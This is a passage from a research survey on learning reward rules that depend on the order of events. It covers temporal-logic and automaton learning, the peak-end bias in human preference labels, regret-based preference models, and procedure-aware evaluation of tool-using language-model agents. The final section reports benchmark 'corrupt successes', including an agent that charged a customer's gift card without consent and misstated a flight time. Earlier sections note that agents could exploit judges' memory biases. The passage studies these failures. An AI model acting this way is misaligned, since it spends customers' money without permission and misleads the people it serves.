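The shortest run may be impossible, however. If any combination of events can happen at any step, the last two candidates already disagree about a two-step run in which the agent first picks an apple and then picks up garbage and an apple at the same time. Roy and Huang call such unrestricted sequences *free traces*. If the program has a model of the environment, it can limit its search to runs that could really happen.

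### Picking up and delivering

Roy and Huang illustrate the method with a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants every pickup to be followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. The formula for this is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), but the user can't write it.

The user first labels a run with a pickup followed by a delivery as acceptable, and a run with both in the same step as unacceptable. The program then asks whether something required is missing, and the user answers that the object should be delivered after a pickup. This answer becomes the hint G(pickup → F deliver), which is true of every acceptable run but weaker than the user's rule because it allows several pickups before one delivery. The program uses the hint to decide which formulas to search first.

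At one point the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires only that some delivery come later, and the rival is the correct formula. The hypothesis accepts a run with two pickups followed by a delivery, but the correct formula rejects it. The user also rejects the run, so the correct formula becomes the hypothesis. Queries continue until no rival is left, which takes 16 labels in total, including the first two. Without the hint it takes 20.

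In this example, as in all the experiments, the user was a program that knew the correct formula.

### What the method guarantees

Roy and Huang prove that the program ends with a formula equivalent to the teacher's rule if three conditions hold. The rule must be among the formulas the program searches, every label must be correct, and the program must compare its hypothesis with all remaining candidates. Each question eliminates at least one possible rule, so the number of questions after the first labels is at most the number of different rules minus one. This bound could be enormous, but a single label usually eliminates many rules.

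They also describe a final check that works even if the program has skipped some rivals. The teacher labels $P$ new runs drawn at random. If the formula predicts all the labels correctly, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its share of errors on runs of this kind is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{P}$$

With 60 runs and 95 percent confidence, this comes to 5 percent.

A wrong formula can still have a low error rate on random runs. To save time, some versions of the learner compared the hypothesis with only three rivals, and they often stopped too early because all three were rewordings of it. On free traces, testing with 60 random runs detected all 44 of the resulting wrong formulas. In the environments with real constraints, 60 runs detected only 3 of 135, and 300 runs detected 21. The formulas that were missed were wrong on at most 0.2 percent of random runs, but an agent in training could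 produce those runs much more often.

### How many questions it took

Roy and Huang tested the learner five times on each of 36 rules of sizes 2 to 7. Twenty rules used free traces with three possible events. The other sixteen came from four standard environments, including an office, a taxi that collects a passenger, and rooms with a locked door. When the learner compared all rivals, it found the correct rule, or one that matches it on every possible trace, in all 180 tests.

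On free traces, this took 16.2 labels on average, or 6.2 more than the ten initial ones. In the environments it took 12.5, which they report as 2.5 further questions. The actual average number of further questions was probably higher than 2.5, because it sometimes took only five labels in total. The ten initial runs therefore can't all have counted separately, presumably because random moves sometimes produced the same sequence of events twice.

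The number of labels grew slowly with the size of the rule, from 10.6 for size 2 to 20.9 for size 7. For size 7, the program went through 3.9 million formulas on average. If these all had different meanings, narrowing them down to one would take 22 labels, even if each label ruled out half of the remaining formulas. Many of the formulas are equivalent, which helps to explain why fewer labels were enough.

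One of the test rules has the form ¬p U (q ∧ F r). If p and r both stand for picking an apple and q for picking up garbage, this is the orchard rule. Rules of its size took 18.6 labels on average to learn. In the earlier calculation, learning a rule that a four-state machine can check took about 450 verdicts on randomly drawn runs. The 450 figure was a guarantee and the 18.6 is an average over a few test cases, but much of the difference comes from choosing the runs well.

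The researchers also helped the program by setting the maximum size to one more than the size of the correct rule. Without this knowledge, the search could take a lot of time and memory. For rules of size 7, a run took about eight seconds with a maximum of 8. In the run they report with a maximum of 9, the number of formulas rose to 31 million, and the search took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

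### Hints that help and hints that mislead

The learner can ask five kinds of question about what is wrong with a run, such as whether something happened that should not have, or whether events came in the wrong order. It can use the answers for *ranking*, comparing the hypothesis with the suggested kinds of rule first, or for *pruning*, searching only those kinds of rule unless none of them fits the labels. The table shows the results when the learner compared all rivals.

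| Hints | Free traces: labels | Free traces: rule found | Environments: labels | Environments: rule found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 100 of 100 | 12.5 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, for ranking | 16.0 | 100 of 100 | 12.4 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, for pruning | 14.6 | 100 of 100 | 10.5 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong, for ranking | 15.7 | 100 of 100 | 12.6 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong, for pruning | 13.7 | 74 of 100 | 8.8 | 43 of 80 |

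Correct hints for pruning saved 10 percent of the labels on free traces and 16 percent in the environments. Wrong hints saved more labels, but the program often returned a wrong formula that happened to fit. Some of these errors hardly matter. In Roy and Huang's example, the learned formula differs from the correct one only for a run with no steps.

Saving two labels seems a small benefit for a risk like this. Pruning would make more sense for larger rules, where the program can't list every candidate, but the teacher may also find it harder to give a correct hint for such rules.

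### Learning the machine from its rewards

An older method learns an automaton instead of a formula. Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, builds a table whose rows are histories and whose columns are possible continuations. Each entry is the teacher's verdict on the history and the continuation together. For the orchard rule, three continuations are enough:

| History so far | Nothing more | Then a | Then ga |
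|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| g | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| ga | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| a | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If two histories have different rows, a machine must be in a different memory state after each. The four rows here correspond to the four memory states of the orchard's reward machine. L* also needs a row for each history with one more event added, to determine how the machine moves between states. The complete table covers 31 different runs, including the empty one.

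L* then proposes a machine, and the teacher must say whether it is exactly right. If it is not, the teacher must provide a run on which it fails. People without training can hardly be expected to do this, and Roy and Huang designed their method to avoid it. They also mention an earlier system by Gavran and colleagues, which starts from a small set of candidate formulas. Users answer questions only about behaviour that separates the candidates, but the set may not include the right formula.

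*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) uses L* to learn reward machines. In its example, an agent can find a treasure map and either sell it or use it to look for treasure. If the agent finds the map and then visits two jewellers, it earns 10 for finding the map, 60 at the first jeweller and 0 at the second, because it has already sold the map. The environment serves as the teacher, and each query returns a reward for every step.

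The agent has to produce a sequence of events itself in order to ask about it. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, a later version of this work, the agent knows how the world responds to its actions, but it sometimes fails to move when it tries. A planning program therefore finds how to produce the required events in the fewest steps on average. The agent can return to the start at any time.

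The agent also has nobody to confirm that a proposed machine is right, so it acts as if the machine were right until it receives a reward that the machine didn't predict. A human expert can supply a value that a good agent should be able to reach. If the proposed machine predicts a lower value, the agent tries random actions until it receives a reward that contradicts the machine. The paper proves that, as long as the expert's value is achievable, the agent will eventually learn a machine that predicts at least that value. Such a machine could still be wrong about situations the agent doesn't encounter.

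In a task where a robot delivers mail and doughnuts on request, the agent needed 6,060 answers on average, and the rewards it received conflicted with its current machine 152 times. A person who took four seconds per answer would need nearly seven hours, and would have to give a reward for each step rather than a single verdict. The method therefore suits an environment that already gives out rewards much better than it suits a human judge. It found a smaller machine than the one the researchers had written, because L* always finds the smallest one and theirs had two pairs of equivalent states.

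### When nobody has listed the events

All these methods start with a list of events, such as g and a, and a program that detects them. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) uses neither. Its method looks for conflicts, in which the same action leads from the same state to the same next state but earns different rewards. Something earlier in the runs must have caused the difference.

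The program assigns a memory state to every step of the recorded runs. Every run must start in the same memory state, and the current memory state and the transition must together determine the next memory state and the reward. The program starts with two memory states and adds another whenever no assignment meets these conditions. Among the assignments that do, it chooses the one with the fewest *hidden triggers*, which are the transitions that change the memory state. An agent then trains with the resulting machine, and the program searches again if a new conflict appears.

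In the orchard, the trigger might be the step on which the agent picks up garbage in a particular cell. A trigger tied to one cell does not capture the general idea of garbage. If there were garbage in three cells, the machine would need three triggers, and none of them would fire for garbage in a fourth cell.

Hyde and Santos tested the method on four office tasks, and the agent learned to do all of them optimally. The program needed between 4 and 44 recorded runs on average. Solving for the machine took a total of 0.1 seconds for the simplest task and about 12,000 seconds for the longest, which was visiting four rooms in order. Another task was to bring both coffee and mail, in either order. The machine sometimes included only one of the two orders, but the agent still performed perfectly.

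Rewards along the way made the search much faster. In a second environment, an agent had to cook, eat and leave, and its rewards depended on how long it had cooked. The program solved the task in an average of 4.4 seconds when the agent received rewards at each stage, and 1,103 seconds when it received the same total only at the end. A harder version took 154 seconds with rewards at each stage, but with a single reward at the end, the program had found no stable solution after 100,000 seconds. A judge who comments during the run could probably help in the same way. But the method assumes that the same history always earns the same reward, and people's comments are unlikely to be that consistent.

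*Neural Reward Machines* addresses the opposite problem, in which the designer knows the rule and its events but a neural network has to learn to recognise the events in images.

### From a known automaton to comparisons

*RLAF* also starts with a known rule, but uses it to produce comparisons instead of rewards. An automaton tracks the subtasks, and the program gives each run the score

$$\text{score}(\tau)=w_s N_s(\tau)-w_d\,d(\tau)$$

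Here $N_s$ is the number of subtasks completed in the right order, and $d$ is the distance from the agent's last position to the next subtask. The weight $w_s$ is much larger than $w_d$, so distance matters mainly when two runs have completed the same number of subtasks. With weights of 10 and 1, an agent that has picked up garbage and stands three cells from an apple scores 7, while one that has completed no subtasks and stands one cell from the garbage scores −1.

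The score doesn't reflect whether a run can still succeed. Suppose one agent has taken an apple first and another has done nothing. Neither has completed a subtask in order, but if the agent that took the apple is closer to the garbage, it gets the higher score, even though it has already broken the judge's rule.

The program uses these scores only to decide which of two runs is better. It then learns a reward function whose returns put the better run ahead by at least a margin $m$. For a better run $\tau_p$ and a worse run $\tau_n$, the loss is

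$$\max\big(0,\;m-(\hat R(\tau_p)-\hat R(\tau_n))\big)$$

With a margin of 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6, and a lead of 1.2 gives no loss. The learned reward depends on the state, the action and the automaton's memory state. Because the automaton supplies all the memory, the program only has to learn the reward values. In the static version, it learns them once from random behaviour, while in the dynamic version it keeps comparing the agent's new runs and updating the reward.

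A second scoring method is meant for moving to a new environment. An agent first learns the same task in a simpler environment, where the program records the average value of each move of the automaton. The program then scores a new run by adding up the values of its moves. In a test on 200 partial runs, agents that continued from the end of a high-scoring run finished the task 94 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent after a low-scoring run.

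The tests covered four grid worlds, a hilly track and a simulated warehouse. The dynamic version was the most efficient in two of the grid worlds after enough training. In the other two, both versions were competitive with hand-written rewards, reward machines and a method based on temporal logic. On the track and in the warehouse, both versions beat all three methods.

It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from using comparisons. The scores included the physical distance to the next subtask, and none of the competing rewards did, so the new method had extra guidance. The paper also describes the competing reward machine inconsistently. In the main text, the machine gives 1 point for each step forward in the task, while in an appendix it gives 5, plus 10 for finishing and a penalty for the wrong order.

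The paper proves that the agent's policy will be nearly optimal under four assumptions. The comparisons must agree with the true goal, the reward function must be able to represent them, the agent must keep trying every action in every situation, and the learned returns must be close to the true returns for most runs. The last assumption is strong, because comparisons show only which run is better, and a ranking alone can leave the best policy undecided.

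*RLAF* could be applied to a human judge's unknown rule only after a program had learned the automaton. A reward machine could then also use that automaton directly.

### What could go wrong with a human judge

Roy and Huang leave tests with people and unreliable labels to future work. Unreliable labels could be a serious problem, because the learner permanently discards every formula that disagrees with a label. If each label has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that 16 labels are all correct is 44 percent. A single wrong label removes the right formula, and the learner then returns another formula that fits the wrong label, or moves on to larger formulas until it finds one that does.

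Asking each question three times and taking the majority would raise the chance to 89 percent, but this would take 48 answers and works only if the mistakes are independent. Someone who overlooks an early apple may overlook it every time. Mistakes also affect the final check, where even a perfect formula would agree with all 60 labels less than 5 percent of the time. A learner better suited to people would lower a formula's score after a disagreement instead of discarding it, but it would need more questions to settle on a formula.

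A judge may also care about an event that isn't on the list, such as whether the neighbour was at home when the agent took an apple. No formula about g and a can express this. If the program shows the judge videos, two runs with the same listed events could get different labels, which would be a useful warning. But once a sequence has been labelled, all the learner's remaining candidates give it the same label, so the learner never queries it again and would miss this warning. If the program shows a written list of events instead, the judge can consider nothing else, and the answers may look consistent only because the list omits what matters.

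Criteria that come in degrees also fit badly, because the teacher can only accept or reject. A judge who thinks each step of trespass makes a run a little worse has to draw a line somewhere, and may draw it in a different place each time. Even a firm limit can require a long formula. The formula for "at most one step outside", G(X F ¬own → own), has size 6. Each further step allowed adds 4 if written the same way, so a limit of three steps has size 14, far beyond the largest search that Roy and Huang report. An automaton needs only five memory states for the same limit, so whether a rule counts as simple depends on the language in which the program searches for it.

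Finally, the judge's rule may change during the questioning, as it did for some participants in the orchard study. The learner treats all labels as equally binding, so it would look for one formula that fits the labels given under both the old rule and the new one. Its questions about what is wrong with a run might cause such changes, as the language model's suggestions did in that study. The learner could repeat some of the earliest runs at the end and, if the answers have changed, ask the judge which ones still count.

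## Does a judgement that depends on order reflect a value or a memory bias?

Suppose a judge in the orchard sees the runs ga and ag many times and always picks ga. The judge may believe that clearing garbage should come first. Or the judge may remember the end of a run better than its beginning, and like ga because it ends with an apple. Both explanations produce the same labels, so we can't tell which one is right from a reward model fitted to those labels. An agent trained on the model learns something the judge wants if the first explanation is right, but learns to exploit the judge's memory if the second is.

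### How people remember an episode

In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial was short. The other began the same way but continued for longer, as the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most people then chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more.

Psychologists explain such choices with the *peak-end rule*, which says that people remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last moment. Its companion is *duration neglect*, the finding that the length of an episode has little effect on how people remember it. If $v_{\text{peak}}$ is the value of the most intense moment and $v_{\text{end}}$ that of the last, the remembered value is

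$$M(\tau)=\frac{v_{\text{peak}}+v_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

A judge who remembers runs in this way can rank them in the opposite order from a judge who adds up the steps. Suppose stealing a neighbour's apple has a value of −8, standing in the neighbour's orchard −4, and staying at home 0:

| Run | Values | Sum | Peak-end value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home, steals, steals | 0, −8, −8 | −16 | −8 |
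| Steals, steals, stands in the neighbour's orchard | −8, −8, −4 | −20 | −6 |

With these numbers in the Bradley-Terry formula, the summing judge picks the first run 98 percent of the time, while the peak-end judge picks the second 88 percent of the time. The second run has the same two thefts as the first and one more step of trespassing, but it ends with the least bad act.

In 1993, George Loewenstein and Dražen Prelec reported that people often want a series of events to improve, for example by saving the better of two restaurant dinners for last. Ordinary discounting would favour having the better dinner first. Forgetting can't explain this preference, because people see the whole series when they choose. They may enjoy having something to look forward to, which is a good reason to care about order.

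These studies concern people's own pains and pleasures, and someone who watches an agent for a few seconds may judge differently. Evaluators also have little to remember in the very short clips that Christiano and colleagues used, but a rule about order requires longer clips, which make memory errors more likely.

The peak-end rule can even imitate the judge who wants garbage cleared before apples. Suppose an apple has a value of 2, a piece of garbage 1 and an idle step (n) 0. The run ga then has a peak-end value of 2 and ag has 1.5, so the peak-end judge prefers ga without having any rule about garbage. Other pairs of runs separate the two judges:

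| Judge | ga or ag | gan or agn | ga or aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants some garbage picked before the first apple | ga | gan | ga |
| Follows the peak-end rule | ga | Tie | Tie |
| Adds up the steps | Tie | Tie | aa |

Adding an idle step to the end of both runs makes the peak-end judge indifferent, because the runs then have the same peak and the same ending. The judge with the rule still prefers the run in which the garbage came first.

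### When the ending shows what comes next

A person might also prefer a clip that ends well because the ending shows where the agent will continue from. This reason involves neither memory nor a preference for a particular order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the damage would come after it ends, yet most people would probably prefer the second.

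Knox and colleagues call the undiscounted sum of rewards in a clip its *partial return*, and compare it with the clip's *regret*, which measures how far the agent departed from the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return the agent can still get from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,u)$ the highest it can get if it first takes action $u$. Then

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,u_t)\big)$$

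Each term is what the agent gave up by its choice at that step. If every action has a certain result, the terms in the middle cancel and leave

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^*(s_0)-\big(R(\tau)+V^*(s_T)\big)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the partial return. The partial-return model of human choice is the familiar Bradley-Terry formula without discounting. The regret model keeps the formula but compares regrets, so people are more likely to choose the clip with less regret:

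$$P_{\text{regret}}(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2)-\text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

Suppose an apple is worth 10, each step costs 1, and the run ends when the agent reaches the apple. The agent starts four steps away, so its best possible return is 10 − 4 = 6. In one clip it takes two steps towards the apple, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. After the first clip the agent can still get 8, so its regret is 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0. After the second it can get only 4, so its regret is 6 − (−2 + 4) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

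The judge is looking ahead, with good reason, though the preference may look like the peak-end rule because the better clip has the better ending. Looking ahead can't explain a preference for ga over ag if both runs start from the same map and end with the same map, because the start and end values are then equal, the sums are equal, and the two runs have the same regret. Regret is a sum over single steps, so it can express a rule about order only if the state records the relevant part of the past.

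The earlier model that adds a value for the final state of a clip uses a similar idea. Regret also subtracts the value of the starting state, so an agent gets no credit for beginning in a good place.

### Which model fits people's choices?

Knox and colleagues tested both models with people recruited online, who judged clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each step lost 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught participants these values as amounts of money and let them drive the van themselves. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

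Within groups of pairs that had the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more (the rank correlation was at least 0.3). So the start and end of a clip affected choices in a way that the sum of rewards could not explain.

They also measured the log loss of each model on choices it had not seen:

| Model | Log loss |
|---|---|
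| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

These losses mean that the partial-return model gave people's answers a typical probability of about 54 percent, and the regret model about 57 percent. The regret model is clearly better, but it leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because participants could judge the two clips equally good, and no model of this kind can achieve a loss below 0.69 on such an answer.

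The regret model also did better when a program used it to learn rewards from the choices. With training sets of about 18 to 90 choices, it led to nearly optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, though the regret model usually still had a slightly higher return. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to help the partial-return model, and without that part, the partial-return model led to worse driving than random moves.

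Partial return has another problem, which would remain even with unlimited data. In the delivery task, adding 2 points to the reward for every step raises the partial return of all clips of equal length by the same amount, so the model predicts exactly the same choices as before. But a step on ordinary road now adds 1 point instead of subtracting 1, so the agent scores highest by driving around forever and never reaching the destination. Comparisons of partial return therefore can't show whether the agent should finish. Regret changes when the best behaviour changes, and Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices made according to regret always identify a reward with the right optimal policies.

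However, the regret model assumes that judges recognise the best behaviour when they see it and reward good decisions over good luck. Suppose a gamble wins 9 or loses 10 with equal chances, and the safe option gives 0. A judge who fits this model prefers the safe option even to a gamble that happened to win. Many people would choose the clip of the winning gamble, which could be another bias or a reasonable answer to a question about outcomes.

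The experiment shows that a label can depend on how a clip ends even when memory doesn't fail. It doesn't show how people judge order for its own sake. The researchers supplied all the values, and each applied to a single step, so participants had no reason to care whether the van collected a coin before or after crossing a brick road.

### Regret for language models

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to language models that solve problems in several steps. They argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done instead. They support this with earlier psychological research on how people imagine future events and alternatives to past ones.

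They also point out that current practice is inconsistent. Many systems label a step in a solution by having a language model finish the problem from there several times and checking how often the answer is right. This label is a forecast about the rest of the solution, but training often treats it as a reward for the step alone.

Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), measures the regret of a step $o$ after the text $h$ as

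$$V^{\pi^*}(h)-Q^{\mu}(h,o)$$

The first term is the value of continuing in the best way from $h$. The second is the value of writing $o$ and then continuing with $\mu$, the policy that actually produced the text. Knox and colleagues instead assume the best possible continuation in both terms. Suppose the best policy would solve a problem 90 percent of the time, both before and after a certain step, while the model that wrote the step goes on to solve it 60 percent of the time. If we count only correct answers, the step has a regret of 0 in the earlier version and 0.3 in RePO. (The full formula also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.)

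Which version is closer to human judgement depends on what readers imagine. An expert may see that the step was sound and blame only what followed, while a reader who expects the writer to get lost may mark the step down. The paper reports consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on human preference datasets. These gains are good evidence for RePO as a training method, but only indirect evidence about how readers judge.

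The state in RePO is the whole text so far, including the question, so it keeps the order of the earlier steps and avoids the problem with the orchard map. But if a reader likes a text with a strong final paragraph, we still can't tell whether they value a strong ending or have forgotten the weak paragraphs before it.

### Teaching people to judge by the model

Researchers can try to make people judge in the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with similar delivery grids in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some participants the partial return or regret of each clip, trained others to work it out themselves, and changed only the wording of the question for others.

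The question for partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the question for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The last two rows of the table come from a grid with tunnels that move the van to a random place. In that grid, regret differs from the *change in expected return*, which also counts good and bad luck. The question for change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

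| Intervention | Model people should follow | People (intervention / control) | Did choices move towards the model? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
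| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Better |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Wording, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Wording, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

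A p-value below 0.01 means that a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the intervention had no effect. The tests treat every answer as independent evidence, but in the training experiment, nearly 500 answers in each group came from only ten people, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

Showing participants the numbers worked even though nobody told them to use them. It isn't practical outside an experiment because it requires the reward function that the program is supposed to learn. Training is practical, but its effect didn't always transfer to a new task. When participants learned to judge by regret on the delivery grid and then judged a spaceship in a new grid with other rewards, their choices matched regret no better than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the trained participants were tired.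 These participants rated their difficulty concentrating at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. The control group's choices also already matched regret closely, which left less room for improvement.

The wording had smaller and less predictable effects. With tunnels, the question meant to encourage judgements by change in expected return moved people significantly towards regret instead. In the original training experiment, people learned to judge by partial return very well, but the program learned a worse reward from their answers. The researchers attributed this to the information that partial return leaves out, so training people to follow a model closely is of limited use if that model can't distinguish a good reward from a bad one.

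Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is easy to check on the delivery grid, where the researchers set the rewards, but a judge in the orchard brings their own values. If a trainer teaches that judge to choose the run with "the highest score so far", and the score doesn't depend on order, the judge will stop reporting that garbage should come first, and the labels will fit the model better because they omit that preference.

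### Keep the effect, remove it, or ask differently

The methods with a memory from earlier sections model an order effect and keep it. This is right if the person cares about the order, but it can be dangerous if the effect comes from the person's memory. Suppose the peak-end judge gives −8 for a theft and 1 for picking up a piece of garbage. An agent that steals once and then picks up a piece of garbage has a peak-end value of −3.5, and so does one that steals ten times first, although the sums are −7 and −79. After the first theft, an agent trained on this reward could keep stealing without lowering its reward, as long as it finished with something pleasant.

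Another response is to model the effect and then remove it. Researchers assume that people's choices come from a reward plus some known distortion, fit both, and train the agent only on the reward. The regret model similarly uses the value of the start and end states to explain choices but passes only $r$ on to the agent. Preference Transformer treats its weights in the same way. But somebody has to decide beforehand which part is distortion. If researchers attribute every preference for a good ending to the peak-end rule, they will also remove the view that an agent should make amends after a theft.

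Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by changing how they ask for judgements, but some changes presuppose more than others. Showing a timeline of events beside each clip, or letting the judge watch it again, helps the judge's memory without favouring any answer. Asking the judge to compare "immediate outcomes", however, specifies what to count. When the cause of an order effect is unknown, it makes sense to try the memory aids first.

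Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking separate questions. In their example, someone can consistently believe that winning a lottery is better than losing it and that buying the ticket was a poor decision. In the orchard, one question could ask which run had the better result and another which agent behaved better. A judge who picks ga only for the second question probably has a view about conduct.

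### How to tell a value from a bias

If poor memory causes an order effect, the effect should shrink when judges can see a timeline, and grow when the clips are longer or when judges have to wait before answering. If the effect reflects a value, it should persist under all these conditions. Researchers could show the same pairs with and without a timeline, including pairs such as gan and agn, where the peak-end rule predicts a tie. This would test the memory explanation directly, though it wouldn't detect every bias, since some errors of judgement persist even when judges can see all the facts.

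Researchers can also ask whether people endorse the effect when they think about it. They could say to a judge, "You chose the run with more trespass, and it ended better. Do you stand by that?" A judge who followed the peak-end rule might well be embarrassed and change the answer, while one who wants garbage cleared first would probably restate that preference.

The surveys by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to this. After training, they asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. From the reported variances, the gap is about 1.7 standard deviations, which is large, though each average comes from ten people. In the spaceship experiment, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6. People therefore seem to approve of taking an agent's prospects into account,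 so a program shouldn't correct for that habit as if it were a mistake. The participants had just heard that "the better path is always the one with" the higher score, which may have made them more likely to agree, but both groups heard this. Nobody asked them about the peak-end rule or order itself.

In the study of respectful agents, some people's definitions changed during the conversation, so asking people to reflect on an order effect could create the value the question was meant to detect. It would help to word the question neutrally and ask it again some days later.

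Judges may also choose strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system. A judge might favour a run with a late clean-up to encourage cleaning, while thinking the other run was no worse. That label reflects neither forgetting nor a view about order, and a timeline wouldn't change it. Researchers would have to ask the judge what they were trying to teach.

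## How are required step orders handled in language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to look up or change a booking. The model writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and its inputs, and another program runs the call and returns the result as text. In customer service, many rules for these agents concern the order of steps. The agent must check who the customer is before opening an account, and get the customer's consent before changing anything.

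In an example from *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking to March 7, which costs 50 dollars. The agent could do this in several ways:

| Run | Final entry | Identity checked before reading? | Consent before the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity, read booking, get consent, change booking | March 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Read booking, get consent, change booking | March 7 | No | Yes |
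| Check identity, read booking, change booking, get consent | March 7 | Yes | No |

All three runs leave the same entry in the database, so a test that checks only the database passes them all. Checking an identity only reads data, and asking for consent only sends a message, so neither changes the booking. The orchard map had the same problem with garbage picked up before the first apple. The last run contains the same four steps as the first, so a checklist would also pass it unless the checklist recorded their order.

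The orchard agent needed an added memory state, but a language-model agent usually receives the whole conversation so far. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) formally treats this text as the agent's state. The typical reward it describes is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so the agent can see whether it has asked for consent, but its reward doesn't depend on whether it asked.

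In τ-bench, a widely used test of language-model agents, a language model plays the customer, and the agent receives a written policy and a set of tools. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) explains that the test compares the final database with a target. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), a newer version, τ²-bench, also requires certain written statements about the run to be true. A statement could require consent before a change, but only if the person who wrote the task thought of it.

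### Correct results reached the wrong way

Cao and colleagues' method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, scores a run on four axes:

- *Utility* is whether the agent completed the task, as the benchmark defines it.
- *Efficiency* covers time, text length, tool calls and needless repetition.
- *Interaction quality* covers how the agent treated the customer, including whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.
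- *Procedural integrity* covers whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data accurately.

A *corrupt success* is a run that the benchmark counts as a success although it fails at least one of six checks. Four of these are the integrity checks, and the other two are respecting the customer's wishes and answering their questions. If $U$ is 1 for a benchmark success and 0 otherwise, and $I_1,\dots,I_6$ are the results of the checks, the stricter score is

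$$U'=U\cdot I_1\cdot I_2\cdot I_3\cdot I_4\cdot I_5\cdot I_6$$

Because this is a product, one failed check makes the score 0, however well the agent did otherwise.

The researchers tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. As in the orchard study, a language model read and judged each run, in this case GPT-5.

| Model and tasks | Benchmark successes | Successes that pass all six checks | Corrupt share of successes |
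|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The stricter score also puts Kimi ahead of Mistral on the retail tasks, reversing their order under the benchmark's count. Reliability falls even further. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58 percent of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24 percent.

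In one of Kimi's corrupt successes, a customer wanted to move a flight to the next day and asked the agent to use a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, and the agent immediately used the customer's gift card instead, without asking again. The run counted as a success because the target entry happened to name the gift card. (The agent had also told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. would leave at 5 p.m.)

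A rule that only required some consent before the change might not catch this, because the customer had agreed to a change, but with a different payment method. The rule has to link each change to consent for that change. The events in the orchard, g and a, had no such details.

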